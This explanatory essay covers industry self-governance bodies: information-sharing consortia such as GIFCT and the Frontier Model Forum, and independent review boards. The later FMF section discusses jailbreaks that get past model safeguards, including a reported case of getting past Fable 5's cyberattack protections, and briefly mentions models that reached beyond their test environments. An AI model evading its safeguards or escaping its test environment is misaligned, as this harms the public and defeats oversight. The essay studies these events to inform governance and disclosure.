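# Industry self-governance bodies for AI: information-sharing consortia and independent review boards

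## What industry self-governance bodies are and why companies set them up

An industry self-governance body is an organisation that companies create or fund to set rules for them, share information among them or review their conduct, without a law requiring it. Nuclear plant operators, chemical manufacturers and social media companies have set up such bodies, and more recently AI developers have too. "AI developers" here means the companies that train frontier models (AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time).

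An information-sharing consortium is a group of companies, often competitors, that exchange data on threats, attacks or harmful material through an agreed channel. In 2016, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed to build a shared database of terrorist content, according to Klonick's *The Facebook Oversight Board* (2020). Such databases hold short digital fingerprints, called hashes, instead of the files themselves. A company can use a hash to recognise a copy of a file that another company has removed. American companies share warnings about computer attacks through Information Sharing and Analysis Centers, which the federal government has encouraged under a 1998 presidential directive, according to *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*.

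An independent review board is a panel of outsiders that examines a company's decisions or plans and gives rulings or advice. One example is Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on whether particular posts may stay on Facebook and Instagram. Companies give such panels many names. *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* defines an ethics board as "a collective body intended to promote an organization's ethical behavior" and counts Meta's Oversight Board as one. That definition is broad enough to also cover a committee of the company's own staff.

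A self-regulatory organisation is a private, industry-funded body that makes and enforces rules for its members under a government agency's supervision, as the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) does for American stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission. The agency's backing gives it a power to compel that a purely voluntary body lacks. *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to govern AI models once they are in use, treats the lack of this power as the defining feature of self-regulation: a voluntary body can bind its members, but not a company that stays out or someone who downloads a model and modifies it at home.

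### Free riding

A company that reports an attack helps its competitors but puts itself at risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing* lists the deterrents: reporting an attack may break privacy law or antitrust law (which forbids competitors from coordinating in ways that harm competition), benefit rivals, and alarm customers and investors. The company gets no reward for reporting, and its competitors can free ride, which means benefiting from others' disclosure or restraint without contributing.

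Free riding can sink an exchange even when disclosure costs nothing. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled two firms that each choose how much to spend on security. Firm 1 minimises

P(x₁, θ₂x₂) · L₁ + x₁

which is its expected loss from a breach plus its own spending. L₁ is the damage a breach would do, x₁ and x₂ are the two firms' spending, and θ₂ is the portion of its security knowledge that firm 2 passes on. P is the probability of a breach, which falls as either x₁ or θ₂x₂ rises.

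In the simplest version of the model, a dollar's worth of shared knowledge replaces a dollar of the firm's own spending. Suppose each firm would spend $100 if it were alone. If both share half of what they know, each can reach the same level of security by spending about $67, because it also gets the use of half the other's $67. If firm 1 then stops sharing while firm 2 continues, firm 2 has to spend $100 again, and firm 1 receives half of that and needs to spend only $50. Firm 2 has the same incentive to stop sharing. Gordon and colleagues prove that when each firm picks its own level of sharing, the only equilibrium is for neither to share anything. Their model also leaves out a simpler motive for not sharing, which is that a firm may win customers when its rival suffers a breach.

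If someone could enforce sharing at no cost, both firms' total costs would fall, but security might not improve. In one of Gordon and colleagues' numerical examples, the firm cuts its own security spending so much that the chance of a breach rises from about 1.85 to 1.94 in a thousand.

AI developers face a similar choice over flaws in their models, except that disclosure costs them something. In an example with invented figures, developers A and B have each found a trick that gets past their own model's safety controls and would also work on the other's model. Telling the other company costs $3 million in bad press, legal risk and help to a rival. A warning is worth $5 million to the company that receives it, because it can repair its model before anyone exploits the flaw.

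| What the two companies do | A's result with no penalty | A's result with a penalty of 4 for silence |
|---|---|---|
| Both disclose | +2 | +2 |
| A discloses, B stays silent | −3 | −3 |
| A stays silent, B discloses | +5 | +1 |
| Both stay silent | 0 | −4 |

Without a penalty, A does better by 3 if it stays silent, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore stay silent and end with 0, although each would have had 2 if both had disclosed. With the penalty, each does better by 1 if it discloses, whatever the other does, so both disclose and neither has to pay the penalty.

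Any penalty above 3 would deter concealment if the consortium always discovered concealed flaws. If it discovers only one in four, the penalty has to exceed 12, and members may well refuse to accept that. They might agree more easily to expulsion. An expelled company gets 0 instead of 2 from each later exchange, so a company that expects at least two more exchanges, and expects the others to find out, would lose more than the 3 it gains by concealing a flaw today.

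Gordon and colleagues suggest a more exact scheme, in which the consortium would charge each firm for the other's actual losses and pay back a fixed sum, set so that the two cancel when both firms behave as they should. Each firm would then treat its rival's losses as its own. But the consortium would have to verify every member's losses and know in advance how spending changes each member's risk, so competitors would have to reveal a great deal to one another. Antitrust law is another obstacle because, as Barnett and King (2008) point out in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, it often forbids an industry's central body to control or punish its members.

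### Shared reputation

Companies have a selfish reason to look after their rivals. Outsiders struggle to tell a careful firm from a careless one, so a bad accident at one plant lowers their opinion of every plant. Barnett and King describe this shared reputation as a commons, a resource that everyone in the industry uses and any company can damage. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the founding chairman of the American nuclear operators' own safety institute said, "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee."

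Barnett and King measured how accidents at American chemical companies affected the share prices of other companies in the industry. They followed the share prices of other companies with chemical operations for five days after each of 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000. In the early years, an average accident cost other firms in the same line of business about 0.3 percent of their share price. The loss rose to about 1.1 percent for the five years after December 1984, when a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. It became negligible after the industry adopted a code of conduct, Responsible Care, at the end of the decade. Over the whole period, the company that had the accident lost about 1.4 percent.

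These proportions change the example of the two AI developers. After Bhopal, bystander companies lost roughly four-fifths as much as the firm at fault. If an accident that costs B 5 also costs A 4, A saves 4 by spending 3 to warn B, so it discloses even without the threat of a penalty. At the earlier ratio of about a fifth, A saves only 1 and stays silent. The comparison is loose, since a percentage point is worth different sums at different companies, but it suggests why industries tend to organise after a disaster rather than before one.

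Responsible Care seems to have worked largely by reassuring people. Earlier studies cited by Barnett and King found that members cut their pollution no faster than non-members did. If a body shields companies from the consequences of one another's accidents, it also weakens each company's reason to warn the others. Responsible Care's members got no more protection than outsiders when another firm had an accident, so a company could benefit without joining.

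*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a race among AI laboratories in which a catastrophe at any one of them destroys every laboratory's stake, while a commercial prize depends on who arrives first. Each laboratory considers the danger to itself and ignores the danger to the rest, so all of them move faster than they would if they decided together. A rule that binds only some of them achieves only part of the reduction in risk. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that a careless developer can push most of the losses from its carelessness onto competitors, and concludes that firms need some way to police each other or share information. Shared risk therefore gives developers a reason to warn each other, but it does not make each developer as careful as the others would like.

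The political economist Elinor Ostrom documented fisheries, forests and water supplies whose users had governed themselves successfully by negotiating rules, monitoring one another and enforcing compliance. Her case studies weakened scholars' long-standing doubt that rivals could govern themselves without a government. Those scholars reasoned that if membership is voluntary and nobody can enforce the rules, each member does best by breaking them, so the body should never form. Monitoring may be harder for AI developers than for a fishing village, because much of what matters happens on competitors' private servers.

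### Why a promise needs an outsider

Careless companies can claim to put safety ahead of revenue as readily as careful ones. Barnett and King set out what is needed for outsiders to learn something about a company from its membership of a scheme. Joining must be too burdensome for poor performers but worthwhile for good ones. Someone credible, usually a third-party auditor, must check compliance, and customers or regulators must be able to reward or punish individual firms. A company that hands real decisions to outsiders has gone some way towards meeting these conditions, because it has accepted that those decisions may go against it.

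Klonick, who observed Facebook's team as it designed the Oversight Board, considers several reasons a company would accept that: goodwill, public relations, a convenient scapegoat for unpopular rulings, and a show of good faith to regulators. She suspects the motive is mostly economic, because people stay on a platform they trust and advertisers pay to reach them. The company can also give up less than it appears to. According to Brookings' *Facebook's Oversight Board makes an imperfect case for private governance*, Facebook gave away the final say on a few hard cases but kept the far more consequential power to write the rules.

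Outside pressure still matters after a self-governance body is founded. According to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, effective schemes rely on campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members, and the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance.

AI developers felt this pressure sharply in 2026. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that legislation moves far more slowly than AI and that AI companies need more separation of power than private firms usually have. By late September, three developers had disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments, and six companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Infosecurity Magazine reported the disclosures in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Eastland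 writes in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that the accord "seeks to sidestep new government rules".

### What independence consists of

Klonick divides a board's independence into jurisdictional (what it has authority over and whether it governs itself), intellectual (whether members can decide without outside control or bias) and financial. Dividing independence into six parts makes it easier to compare different kinds of bodies. The six are funding, appointment and removal of members, access to information, power to make binding decisions, freedom to publish, and ability to survive if the company loses interest.

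One worry is that a company that can stop a review body's funding can influence its decisions. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares AI companies that fund their own evaluators with bond issuers who paid for their own credit ratings, an arrangement that undermined public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026) call for irrevocable funding, which the company cannot take back. They sit on Meta's Oversight Board, so they are recommending arrangements much like their own.

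The company usually has to choose at least some of the first members, since the body does not yet exist to choose its own. After that, it matters who picks their successors and who can dismiss them. Yoshino and Lemos ask for fixed, staggered terms and removal only for cause, so that nobody loses a seat over an unwelcome ruling.

A self-governance body can have secure funding and distinguished members but little access to information. In July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations wrote that each company grants access to its frontier models at its own discretion, one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement. Under those terms, an evaluator examines what the company chooses to show. Access also determines how often a consortium discovers concealed flaws, and so how large a penalty it needs to deter companies from concealing them.

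A body's power to bind a company depends on whether it issues decisions, which the company has promised in advance to carry out, or recommendations, which the company may refuse, sometimes with a duty to reply publicly. The scope of this power matters as much as its strength. A board that can make binding rulings only on trivial matters constrains a company less than an adviser with a wide remit whose advice is embarrassing to ignore.

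A body's recommendations get much of their force from its freedom to publish, since a company faces no consequences for a refusal that nobody hears about. That freedom must have limits, because members of a consortium share information partly because outsiders can't see it, and the Council on Foreign Relations expects tests of frontier models to produce findings that are sensitive for national security. But a body can keep technical details secret and still be free to announce, without the company's permission, that the company denied it access or rejected its advice.

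Whether a self-governance body will last is the hardest thing to judge at the outset, because companies often create these bodies in a crisis that later passes. Irrevocable funding helps until it runs out, but the founding documents also matter, especially the rules on who may change them. Klonick found that under the original bylaws of Facebook's board, only the company could amend the section on which content the board may review, after consulting the board and its trustees. If a company with that power tires of its board, it can leave the board in place and decline to extend its remit as the business moves on to other products.

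## The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT, or "the Forum") is a non-profit organisation through which technology companies share information about terrorist material on their services. Four companies set it up in 2017, when governments were pressing them to deal with Islamic State propaganda. They reorganised it after a gunman broadcast his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019. It still operates, although one of the founding companies has left.

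### Origins

Islamic State recruited openly on Twitter, Facebook and other public sites, and by December 2015 it had attracted an estimated 30,000 fighters from more than 85 countries. The European Commission, the United Nations and individual governments called the companies to meetings to explain how they found and removed terrorist material. Fink and Saltman (2025), both senior executives of the Forum, write in *Fighting Terror with Tech* that company representatives began comparing notes in the hallways and during coffee breaks at these meetings. A recruiter might approach someone on a large platform and then move the conversation to a smaller, less regulated one, so no single company could follow the whole process.

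In December 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared database of hashes. In June 2017 they launched the Forum, which they ran themselves. By the end of 2017 the database held 40,000 hashes and seven more companies had joined it.

At first, members could add only material connected to people and groups on the UN Security Council's sanctions list for al-Qaeda and Islamic State. This rule let the companies avoid arguing about who counts as a terrorist, but it excluded material from white supremacists. On 15 March 2019 a white supremacist killed 51 worshippers in Christchurch, broadcast the murders live on Facebook and published a 74-page manifesto. Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies of the video in the first 24 hours. Users were uploading about one copy every second to YouTube.

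The gunman was not on any UN list, so the companies made an exception and created a separate label for his material. Fink and Saltman report that within 48 hours the database held hashes of more than 800 visually distinct versions of the video.

That September, New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, France's president, Emmanuel Macron, and company leaders announced at the United Nations that the Forum would become an independent organisation. It began work as a separate non-profit in 2020. More companies wanted to join by then, and it made sense for the Forum's own staff, rather than the applicants' competitors, to assess them. But the four founders became its board, so they kept control of it.

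### How the database works

Suppose a moderator at company A finds an execution video that a terrorist group has published. Company A computes a hash of the video, checks that it fits the Forum's inclusion rules, attaches a label and uploads the hash. Company A does not share the video itself or any information about the user who posted it.

Company B computes a hash for each new upload and compares it with the database. When it finds a match, it sends the upload to a human reviewer and then decides under its own terms of service whether to remove the video, restrict it or leave it up. According to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report*, adding a hash triggers no automatic action on any other company's platform, and each company decides how much it uses the database.

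Members can still add material under the UN list. They can now also add it under a label for behaviour, which covers glorification of terrorist acts, graphic violence, recruitment and instruction, and imminent credible threats, or under a label for a particular attack, such as Christchurch. Since a 2021 review of the rules, the database has also covered attackers' manifestos and branded propaganda in formats such as PDF.

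An ordinary file hash changes completely when someone alters a single pixel, which would make the database easy to evade. Image matching therefore uses a hash that stays similar when the picture stays similar. In an example with invented numbers, each hash is a string of 256 ones and zeros, and a company treats two images as a match if their hashes differ in at most 31 places. Company A has hashed a propaganda photograph, and users of company B upload five images.

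| Image uploaded to company B | Places where its hash differs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The same photograph, compressed | 6 | Match |
| The same photograph with a logo added | 24 | Match |
| The same photograph, cropped and mirrored | 90 | No match |
| A news report showing the photograph full screen | 14 | Match |
| An unrelated holiday photograph | 128 | No match |

Company B misses the mirrored copy. It could raise its threshold to 90, but then it would start to flag innocent pictures. If the hashes of unrelated images behaved like random strings, two of them would differ in 90 places or fewer about 1.2 times in a million. Company B compares every upload with the whole database, so against 2.4 million hashes, roughly the number in the Forum's database, each innocent picture would produce about three false matches. At a threshold of 31, accidental matches of this kind practically never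 happen.

Hashing the mirrored copy separately is the safer remedy. This probably helps explain why the Forum has 2.4 million hashes for only about 408,000 distinct items, or roughly six per item.

No threshold can separate the news report from the original, because both contain the same picture. A reviewer at company B has to look at the context, so the system's accuracy depends on that reviewer as much as on the mathematics.

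### Responding to an attack

The improvised response to Christchurch grew into a standing procedure, the Incident Response Framework. Members and staff alert one another to violence that may produce online material, and in 2025 they did so for 113 incidents. For events that meet its criteria, the Forum formally activates the framework. Since a revision in September 2025 there have been three types of activation:

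- A Perpetrator Content Incident applies when an attacker or accomplice has filmed or broadcast the violence. Members can then add hashes of the recording to the database.
- A Digital Footprint Incident applies when the attacker had a significant online presence but made no recording of the attack.
- An Incident Advisory applies when the facts are very unclear or the event has no obvious end. The Forum can change it to another type as it learns more.

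If a man broadcasts a stabbing, for instance, the Forum's Operating Board must formally decide whether to activate the first type, with the executive director taking part if needed. Staff then review the footage and tell members and the relevant governments that it is circulating. Members upload hashes under a label for that attack and search their own services for matches. They later receive a bulletin about the attack and the ideology behind it, and the Forum holds a debriefing with governments and civil society groups. Speed matters a great deal, as the YouTube figure from Christchurch shows, but GIFCT's annual report does not give figures for how long these decisions take.

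Most activations do not involve the database. GIFCT opened it to new material in only two of the 14 activations in 2025, after stabbings in Pirkkala, Finland, and Odintsovo, near Moscow. Attacks with recordings became more frequent in 2026. GIFCT's *News & Updates* lists four Perpetrator Content Incidents between May and September, in San Diego, Montreal, Schongau in Germany and Zagreb.

### Who controls the Forum

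The Operating Board provides the budget and oversees the organisation. Until recently only founding companies sat on it. In 2024 the board changed its bylaws to admit others, and in late 2025 the members elected Discord and Twitch to one-year seats for 2026. Meta, Microsoft and YouTube still hold three of the five seats. They have also supplied the last three chairs: Microsoft in 2024, YouTube in 2025 and Meta in 2026.

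The fourth founder, X (formerly Twitter), gave up its board seat and then left the Forum in 2025 "to focus on its internal trust and safety efforts", as GIFCT puts it. The Forum was already concerned in August 2024 about material that Hamas had posted on X, according to Israel Hayom's *Tech online anti-terror group issues concern over Hamas content* (2024). A year earlier, the Forum's outside advisers had warned that some members were not meeting the basic commitment to address terrorist content. They named no company, but they asked the board to hold its own companies to the same standards as everyone else.

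Those advisers sit on the Independent Advisory Committee, a group of volunteers from civil society, governments and international organisations. Under the rules on GIFCT's *Governance* page, civil society must have a majority, the chair must come from outside government, and any government represented must belong to the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of states that have pledged to protect rights on the internet. The Operating Board reviews and updates the committee's membership, so the companies have a say in who advises them.

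The board and the Forum's staff may ignore the committee's advice if they tell the committee why, its chair at the time, Ghayda Hassan, wrote in GIFCT's *Independent Advisory Committee Annual Report 2024 and Forward Plan for 2025* (2025). This requirement has worked unevenly. In GIFCT's *Independent Advisory Committee Annual Report* (2023), the committee complained that it often could not tell which advice the board had accepted. It also said the board had left it out of decisions about which companies could join and had chosen a new executive director without consulting it "despite repeated requests". Some civil society members lost motivation as a result.

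The committee can publish freely, which has given it some influence. Its complaints appear on the Forum's website, along with the board's response. In 2023 the committee asked the board to add a smaller platform by the middle of 2024. The board changed its bylaws that summer, and the election followed more than a year later. The result only partly met the request, since Discord and Twitch are large services and Twitch belongs to Amazon.

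A company must meet six conditions to join the Forum. It has to ban terrorist activity in its public rules, handle users' reports and appeals, be willing to explore technical tools, publish regular transparency reports, publicly commit to human rights, and support civil society groups that challenge extremism. These conditions have changed what some companies do. In 2025, three companies working with the Forum's membership staff published their first transparency reports, and six publicly committed to human rights.

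Tech Against Terrorism and the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility used to advise applicants on meeting the conditions, and Business for Social Responsibility also carried out human rights reviews. The Forum took over the advisory work in 2025 and planned to bring the human rights reviews in-house from 2026. The advisory committee welcomed the change as more efficient. The change also means that the Forum, which its members fund, now checks those members itself. This is weaker than the third-party audit that Barnett and King consider necessary for outsiders to treat membership as evidence of anything.

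The Forum has little control over a company after it joins. A member can keep its membership without uploading any hashes or using those that other members upload. GIFCT names 23 services and companies that use the database or are preparing to do so, and the list includes none of the seven platforms that joined in 2025.

### Money

The Forum is a small organisation that spent about $3.2 million in 2025, while its members' services had more than 5 billion monthly users between them. It spent $215,588 on the database and incident response combined, or about 7 percent of the total. The largest expense was support for members, at $1.2 million. The Forum also spent $391,669 on its academic research network, based at King's College London.

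Member contributions were voluntary until 2025. At the end of 2021, the Forum began suggesting amounts based on each company's revenue, with a leadership level above $750,000. Members gave $3,207,500 in 2024, according to GIFCT. If Meta, Microsoft and YouTube each gave at the leadership level that year, they supplied at least 70 percent of the money. Other members could free ride by using the database and receiving the alerts for little or nothing.

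In 2025 the Forum made dues compulsory. Contributions from members and outside sources rose to $3,760,921, and the Forum went from a shortfall of about $98,000 in 2024 to a surplus of about $522,000. The annual report does not list the dues rates, so outsiders can't work out how much the Forum still depends on its founders. Broader funding would make it easier for the Forum to survive the loss of another founder. But compulsory dues may deter small platforms, which the advisory committee has been urging the Forum to recruit.

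### The record

The Forum's annual reports for 2024 and 2025 contain these figures:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Members at the end of the year | 33 | 39 |
| Hashes in the database | about 2.3 million | about 2.4 million |
| Distinct images, videos and texts | about 408,000 | about 408,000 |
| Incident activations | 7 | 14, in 7 countries |
| Hashes on which another member gave feedback | about 2% | about 2% |

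Membership has broadened. The members that joined in 2025 were TikTok, Snap, Roblox, SoundCloud, GitHub, 4D Hype and Anthropic, an AI developer that exchanges information about AI models through a separate body. But the total slightly overstates the Forum's breadth, because it counts platforms rather than independent companies. GitHub, for example, belongs to Microsoft. In its 2024 report, the advisory committee observed that many members were subsidiaries and that the then-newest members did not have a great deal of terrorist material on their platforms. It conceded that many riskier platforms may not want to join.

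The number of activations is hard to interpret too. It appears to have doubled to 14 in 2025, but six of those were Incident Advisories, the flexible type that the Forum introduced in its September revision. Some of the increase may therefore reflect a broader procedure rather than more attacks or a faster response. The 2024 count is also uncertain, because the Forum's report for that year lists seven activations and the table in the next year's report lists five.

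The number of hashes connected with each activation also varies widely. Members hold 119,764 hashes connected with a killing in Udaipur, India, in 2022, and three connected with a shooting at a bank in Louisville, Kentucky, in 2023. Four attacks (Udaipur, Christchurch, Buffalo and Halle) account for about 95 percent of all hashes with an incident label.

More hashes can mean that members are working harder or that terrorists' supporters are producing more altered copies, so a growing database is not necessarily a sign of success either. The Forum's database gained about 123,500 hashes in 2025, but the number of distinct items hardly changed. In 2024, distinct items rose by 38,000, while the total number of hashes fell slightly because members removed entries they no longer needed.

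None of this shows that less terrorist material spread. The Forum's annual reports leave out the figures needed to show that: how many uploads matched a shared hash, how many people saw the material before a company removed it, and how much a company caught that it would otherwise have missed.

The best available figures come from the Christchurch attack. Facebook removed 1.5 million copies of the video on the first day and blocked 1.2 million of them before anyone could view them, so about 300,000 got onto the site at least briefly. This is evidence that matching works on a large scale, but it is little evidence about the value of sharing hashes, because Facebook had the original broadcast and did not need another company's hash to recognise it. A fairer test would be whether a small platform that had never seen the video blocked it using Facebook's hashes. Such platforms may well have benefited,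 but nobody has published the data.

Removing material from members' services could also push it elsewhere. Fink and Saltman describe how jihadist propaganda spread through a large network of other sites as the larger platforms cracked down. If the most exposed platforms stay out of the Forum, the amount of material on members' services can fall much more than the total amount online. The researchers the Forum funds track some of this movement, and in 2025 they reported 48 accounts or pieces of content to members. The Forum also plans to let investigators share other kinds of information, such as web addresses, under a new confidentiality agreement, which would help with material that has no hash yet.

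### "Content cartels"

The best-known criticism of the Forum is *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020), an essay by the legal scholar Evelyn Douek for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Douek used "content cartels" to describe platforms that work together to remove material or people without adequate outside oversight.

When companies make these decisions separately, one company's mistake does limited damage, because the same video can stay up elsewhere and people can compare the companies' rules. A shared database weakens that protection. If company A wrongly hashes a lawful video, the error can reach every other member, and the public has no way to see the entry and object to it. A small company with few moderators is likely to accept a large company's judgement, which gives the largest companies influence over speech on services they don't own. Douek did not reject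 all cooperation, but argued that it should be more transparent and accountable.

Companies first used hash databases widely against images of child sexual abuse, which are illegal in almost any setting. Terrorist material is harder to classify because a clip of an execution can be propaganda on one page and evidence of a war crime on another. Among the Forum's hashes with a behavioural label, about 76 percent are labelled as glorifying terrorist acts and only 2 percent as imminent credible threats. The glorification category leaves plenty of room for disagreement.

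The Forum's main reply is that it removes nothing. Members use one another's hashes to find material and then decide for themselves what to do with it. This is a good answer for a company such as Microsoft, which can afford reviewers, but it is less convincing for small platforms. Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* points out that they have less capacity to investigate a match. The Initiative, an alliance that includes technology companies and human rights groups, adds that Muslims, LGBTQ+ people and speakers of minority languages are more likely to have content wrongly removed, and that removed evidence may be impossible to recover. It also credits the Forum with assessing its effects on human rights and consulting civil society.

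In July 2020 Human Rights Watch and other rights groups wrote to the Forum's first executive director, Nicholas Rasmussen, a former head of the US National Counterterrorism Center. They objected to the secrecy around the database and to government seats on the advisory committee, because officials might use those seats to press for the removal of lawful speech. The Forum's rule that civil society must have a majority on the committee partly addresses the second objection, but the Forum has not always met it. In March 2025 only ten of the committee's twenty members were from civil society, alongside eight governments and two international organisations. According to the current list, the committee has ten civil society members and eight governmental or international ones.

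The Forum has gone further in responding to complaints of bias. It commissioned a human rights assessment from Business for Social Responsibility, which found that the people it consulted widely believed the database focused disproportionately on Islamist rather than white supremacist content. GIFCT acknowledged this. Its move from a list of groups to labels for behaviour was largely a response to the complaints. It is unclear whether the change corrected the imbalance, because the annual reports do not break down the hashes by ideology.

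Outside access remains the weakest point. Only the Forum's staff and members who have signed an information-sharing agreement can use the database. Opening it to researchers would not be enough for an audit, because nobody can turn a hash back into a picture and the Forum does not store the originals. An auditor would have to ask each company for the material behind its entries. Companies delete that material when their retention periods end but do not have to remove the corresponding hashes, so the database can contain hashes that nobody can check any more.

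The closest thing to an outside review took place in 2024, when researchers from START, the National Consortium for the Study of Terrorism and Responses to Terrorism, led a working group on the database. The group included representatives of member companies and experts from six government and civil society organisations. It examined the inclusion rules, how members use the database and how well it works, and recommended ways to make it more transparent and accurate. The Forum convened the group itself, so the review was not an independent audit.

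Among other problems, the group found that members face barriers to giving feedback on one another's hashes. Companies can review and remove the hashes they uploaded, and other members can use feedback to dispute an entry or its label. GIFCT promised to implement the recommendations throughout 2025. At the end of that year, members had commented on about 2 percent of the hashes, the same share as a year earlier.

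## The Frontier Model Forum and information sharing between AI developers

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is a non-profit organisation through which six AI developers warn one another about their models' flaws and dangerous capabilities, and about attacks on the models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta have since joined. Like GIFCT, it is an information-sharing consortium, but it publishes far less about its results.

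### Members and money

Members fund the FMF through fees. Their representatives make up its operating board, which oversees the executive director, Chris Meserole, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page. The FMF does not lobby.

When the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) launched, its founders promised an advisory board "drawing from a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives", in the words of its *Our purpose* statement. The FMF's current description of its governance mentions only the operating board, and the FMF appears to have no equivalent of GIFCT's outside advisers, who can at least publish their complaints.

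The FMF also runs the AI Safety Fund, which makes research grants. Longterm Wiki reports that the FMF took over direct management of the fund in June 2025, after the Meridian Institute closed. If so, the FMF's member companies now oversee grants to researchers who study their models. Chris Meserole told a House subcommittee in June 2026 that the FMF had allocated more than $10 million to AI security research and evaluations (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026).

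The most notable American developer outside the FMF is xAI, which makes the Grok models. For membership, the FMF counts a model as "frontier" if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. A company can trail the leaders by several months and still meet that definition, so capability alone probably does not explain xAI's absence. Nvidia and the Chinese developers are also not members. A jailbreak (a technique for getting a model to do something its safeguards should block) may well work on the models of these companies, but they will not receive a warning sent only to FMF members.

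### The March 2025 agreement

The founders gave the FMF the job of building a secure channel for sharing information, but the members did not sign an agreement to use one until March 2025. The FMF had spent the previous year working out with their lawyers and technical experts what they could share, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement is voluntary and has three categories:

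- Vulnerabilities are flaws that compromise a model's safety or security. They include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the material a model learns from.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. A member might describe a hacking group's methods or list the internet addresses it uses.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone develop a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

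Companies have different reasons to withhold information in each category. Reporting a threat is fairly easy because it reflects badly on the attacker, not the company. Reporting a vulnerability exposes a weakness in the company's own product. Reporting a capability may reveal to competitors how good an unreleased model is, which is some of the most valuable commercial information an AI developer has.

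Members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed on what a recipient may do with shared information. The Forum's May 2026 issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety or security. If company A shares a jailbreak, company B may use it to improve its filters, design a test or generate training examples that teach its own model to refuse. It may not use the jailbreak to improve its product in other ways. This restriction is hard to enforce because B's engineers can't forget what they have learned about A's model when they plan their own next model.

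### From discovery to the other members

Suppose a researcher at company A finds that phrasing requests a certain way gets A's model to help attack a power company's computers. The Frontier Model Forum's publications show roughly how that finding could reach company B, though many details remain private.

| Step | What outsiders can find out |
|---|---|
| A confirms that the jailbreak works and judges how serious it is | Nothing, unless A publishes its findings |
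| A checks whether the agreement covers it | The three categories, but not the text of the agreement |
| A sends the details to the other members in confidence | That a channel exists, but not what A sent or how long it waited |
| B tries the jailbreak on its own model | Nothing, unless B publishes the result |
| B repairs its model or improves its filters | The permitted uses, but not whether B changed anything |
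| A publishes an account of the jailbreak | Whatever A chooses to include |

Publication can come earlier in the information-sharing process. While members were still negotiating the agreement, the FMF arranged for researchers at other member companies to receive notice of jailbreaks that Anthropic published and of OpenAI's misuse reports.

The timing of the third step is the difficult part. If A warns the others before repairing its own model, it gives five competitors a working attack on its product, but waiting leaves the other companies' users exposed. The FMF has not published a deadline for the warning or any rule requiring A to send one.

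Members also need some agreement about which jailbreaks are serious, or each will decide for itself what to report. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the industry had no common scale, and that the company was drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft has four criteria: how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could find it. A jailbreak that anyone can copy from the internet would score high on the last criterion, but low on the first if older models give the same help without it.

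### Amazon, Anthropic and the government

Anthropic proposed the scale after a jailbreak had led the government to restrict its newest models. In June 2026, Amazon researchers testing Anthropic's just-released Fable 5 found a way past its safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the flaw to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to speak to the Treasury secretary, which he did the same day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) makes Amazon's role sound more deliberate, reporting that the company called officials that night to share its report.

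The next day the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone. It began restoring Mythos 5 to some American organisations after 26 June and returned Fable 5 to general use on 1 July. By then it had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Anthropic also discovered that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found for Amazon's researchers.

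Amazon and Anthropic are both FMF members, but neither Herrera and Nolan's account nor Anthropic's mentions the FMF. Amazon had little need of a consortium to contact Anthropic, since it had invested at least $13 billion in the company. The FMF's channel would be more useful for warning the other four members, but it is not publicly known whether anyone used it to do so.

The episode gives members a new reason not to disclose flaws in their own models. In the earlier example of two developers, warning a competitor cost $3 million, but nearly three weeks without a flagship model would cost a large developer far more. A company that tells five competitors about a flaw now risks one of them telling a cabinet secretary. The agreement's limits on use may forbid that, but confirming it would require reading the agreement. However, Amazon's discovery shows that members test one another's models,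 so a company that hides a flaw can't count on it staying hidden.

### Sharing information about model copying

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies were using the FMF to detect Chinese competitors copying their models. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter.

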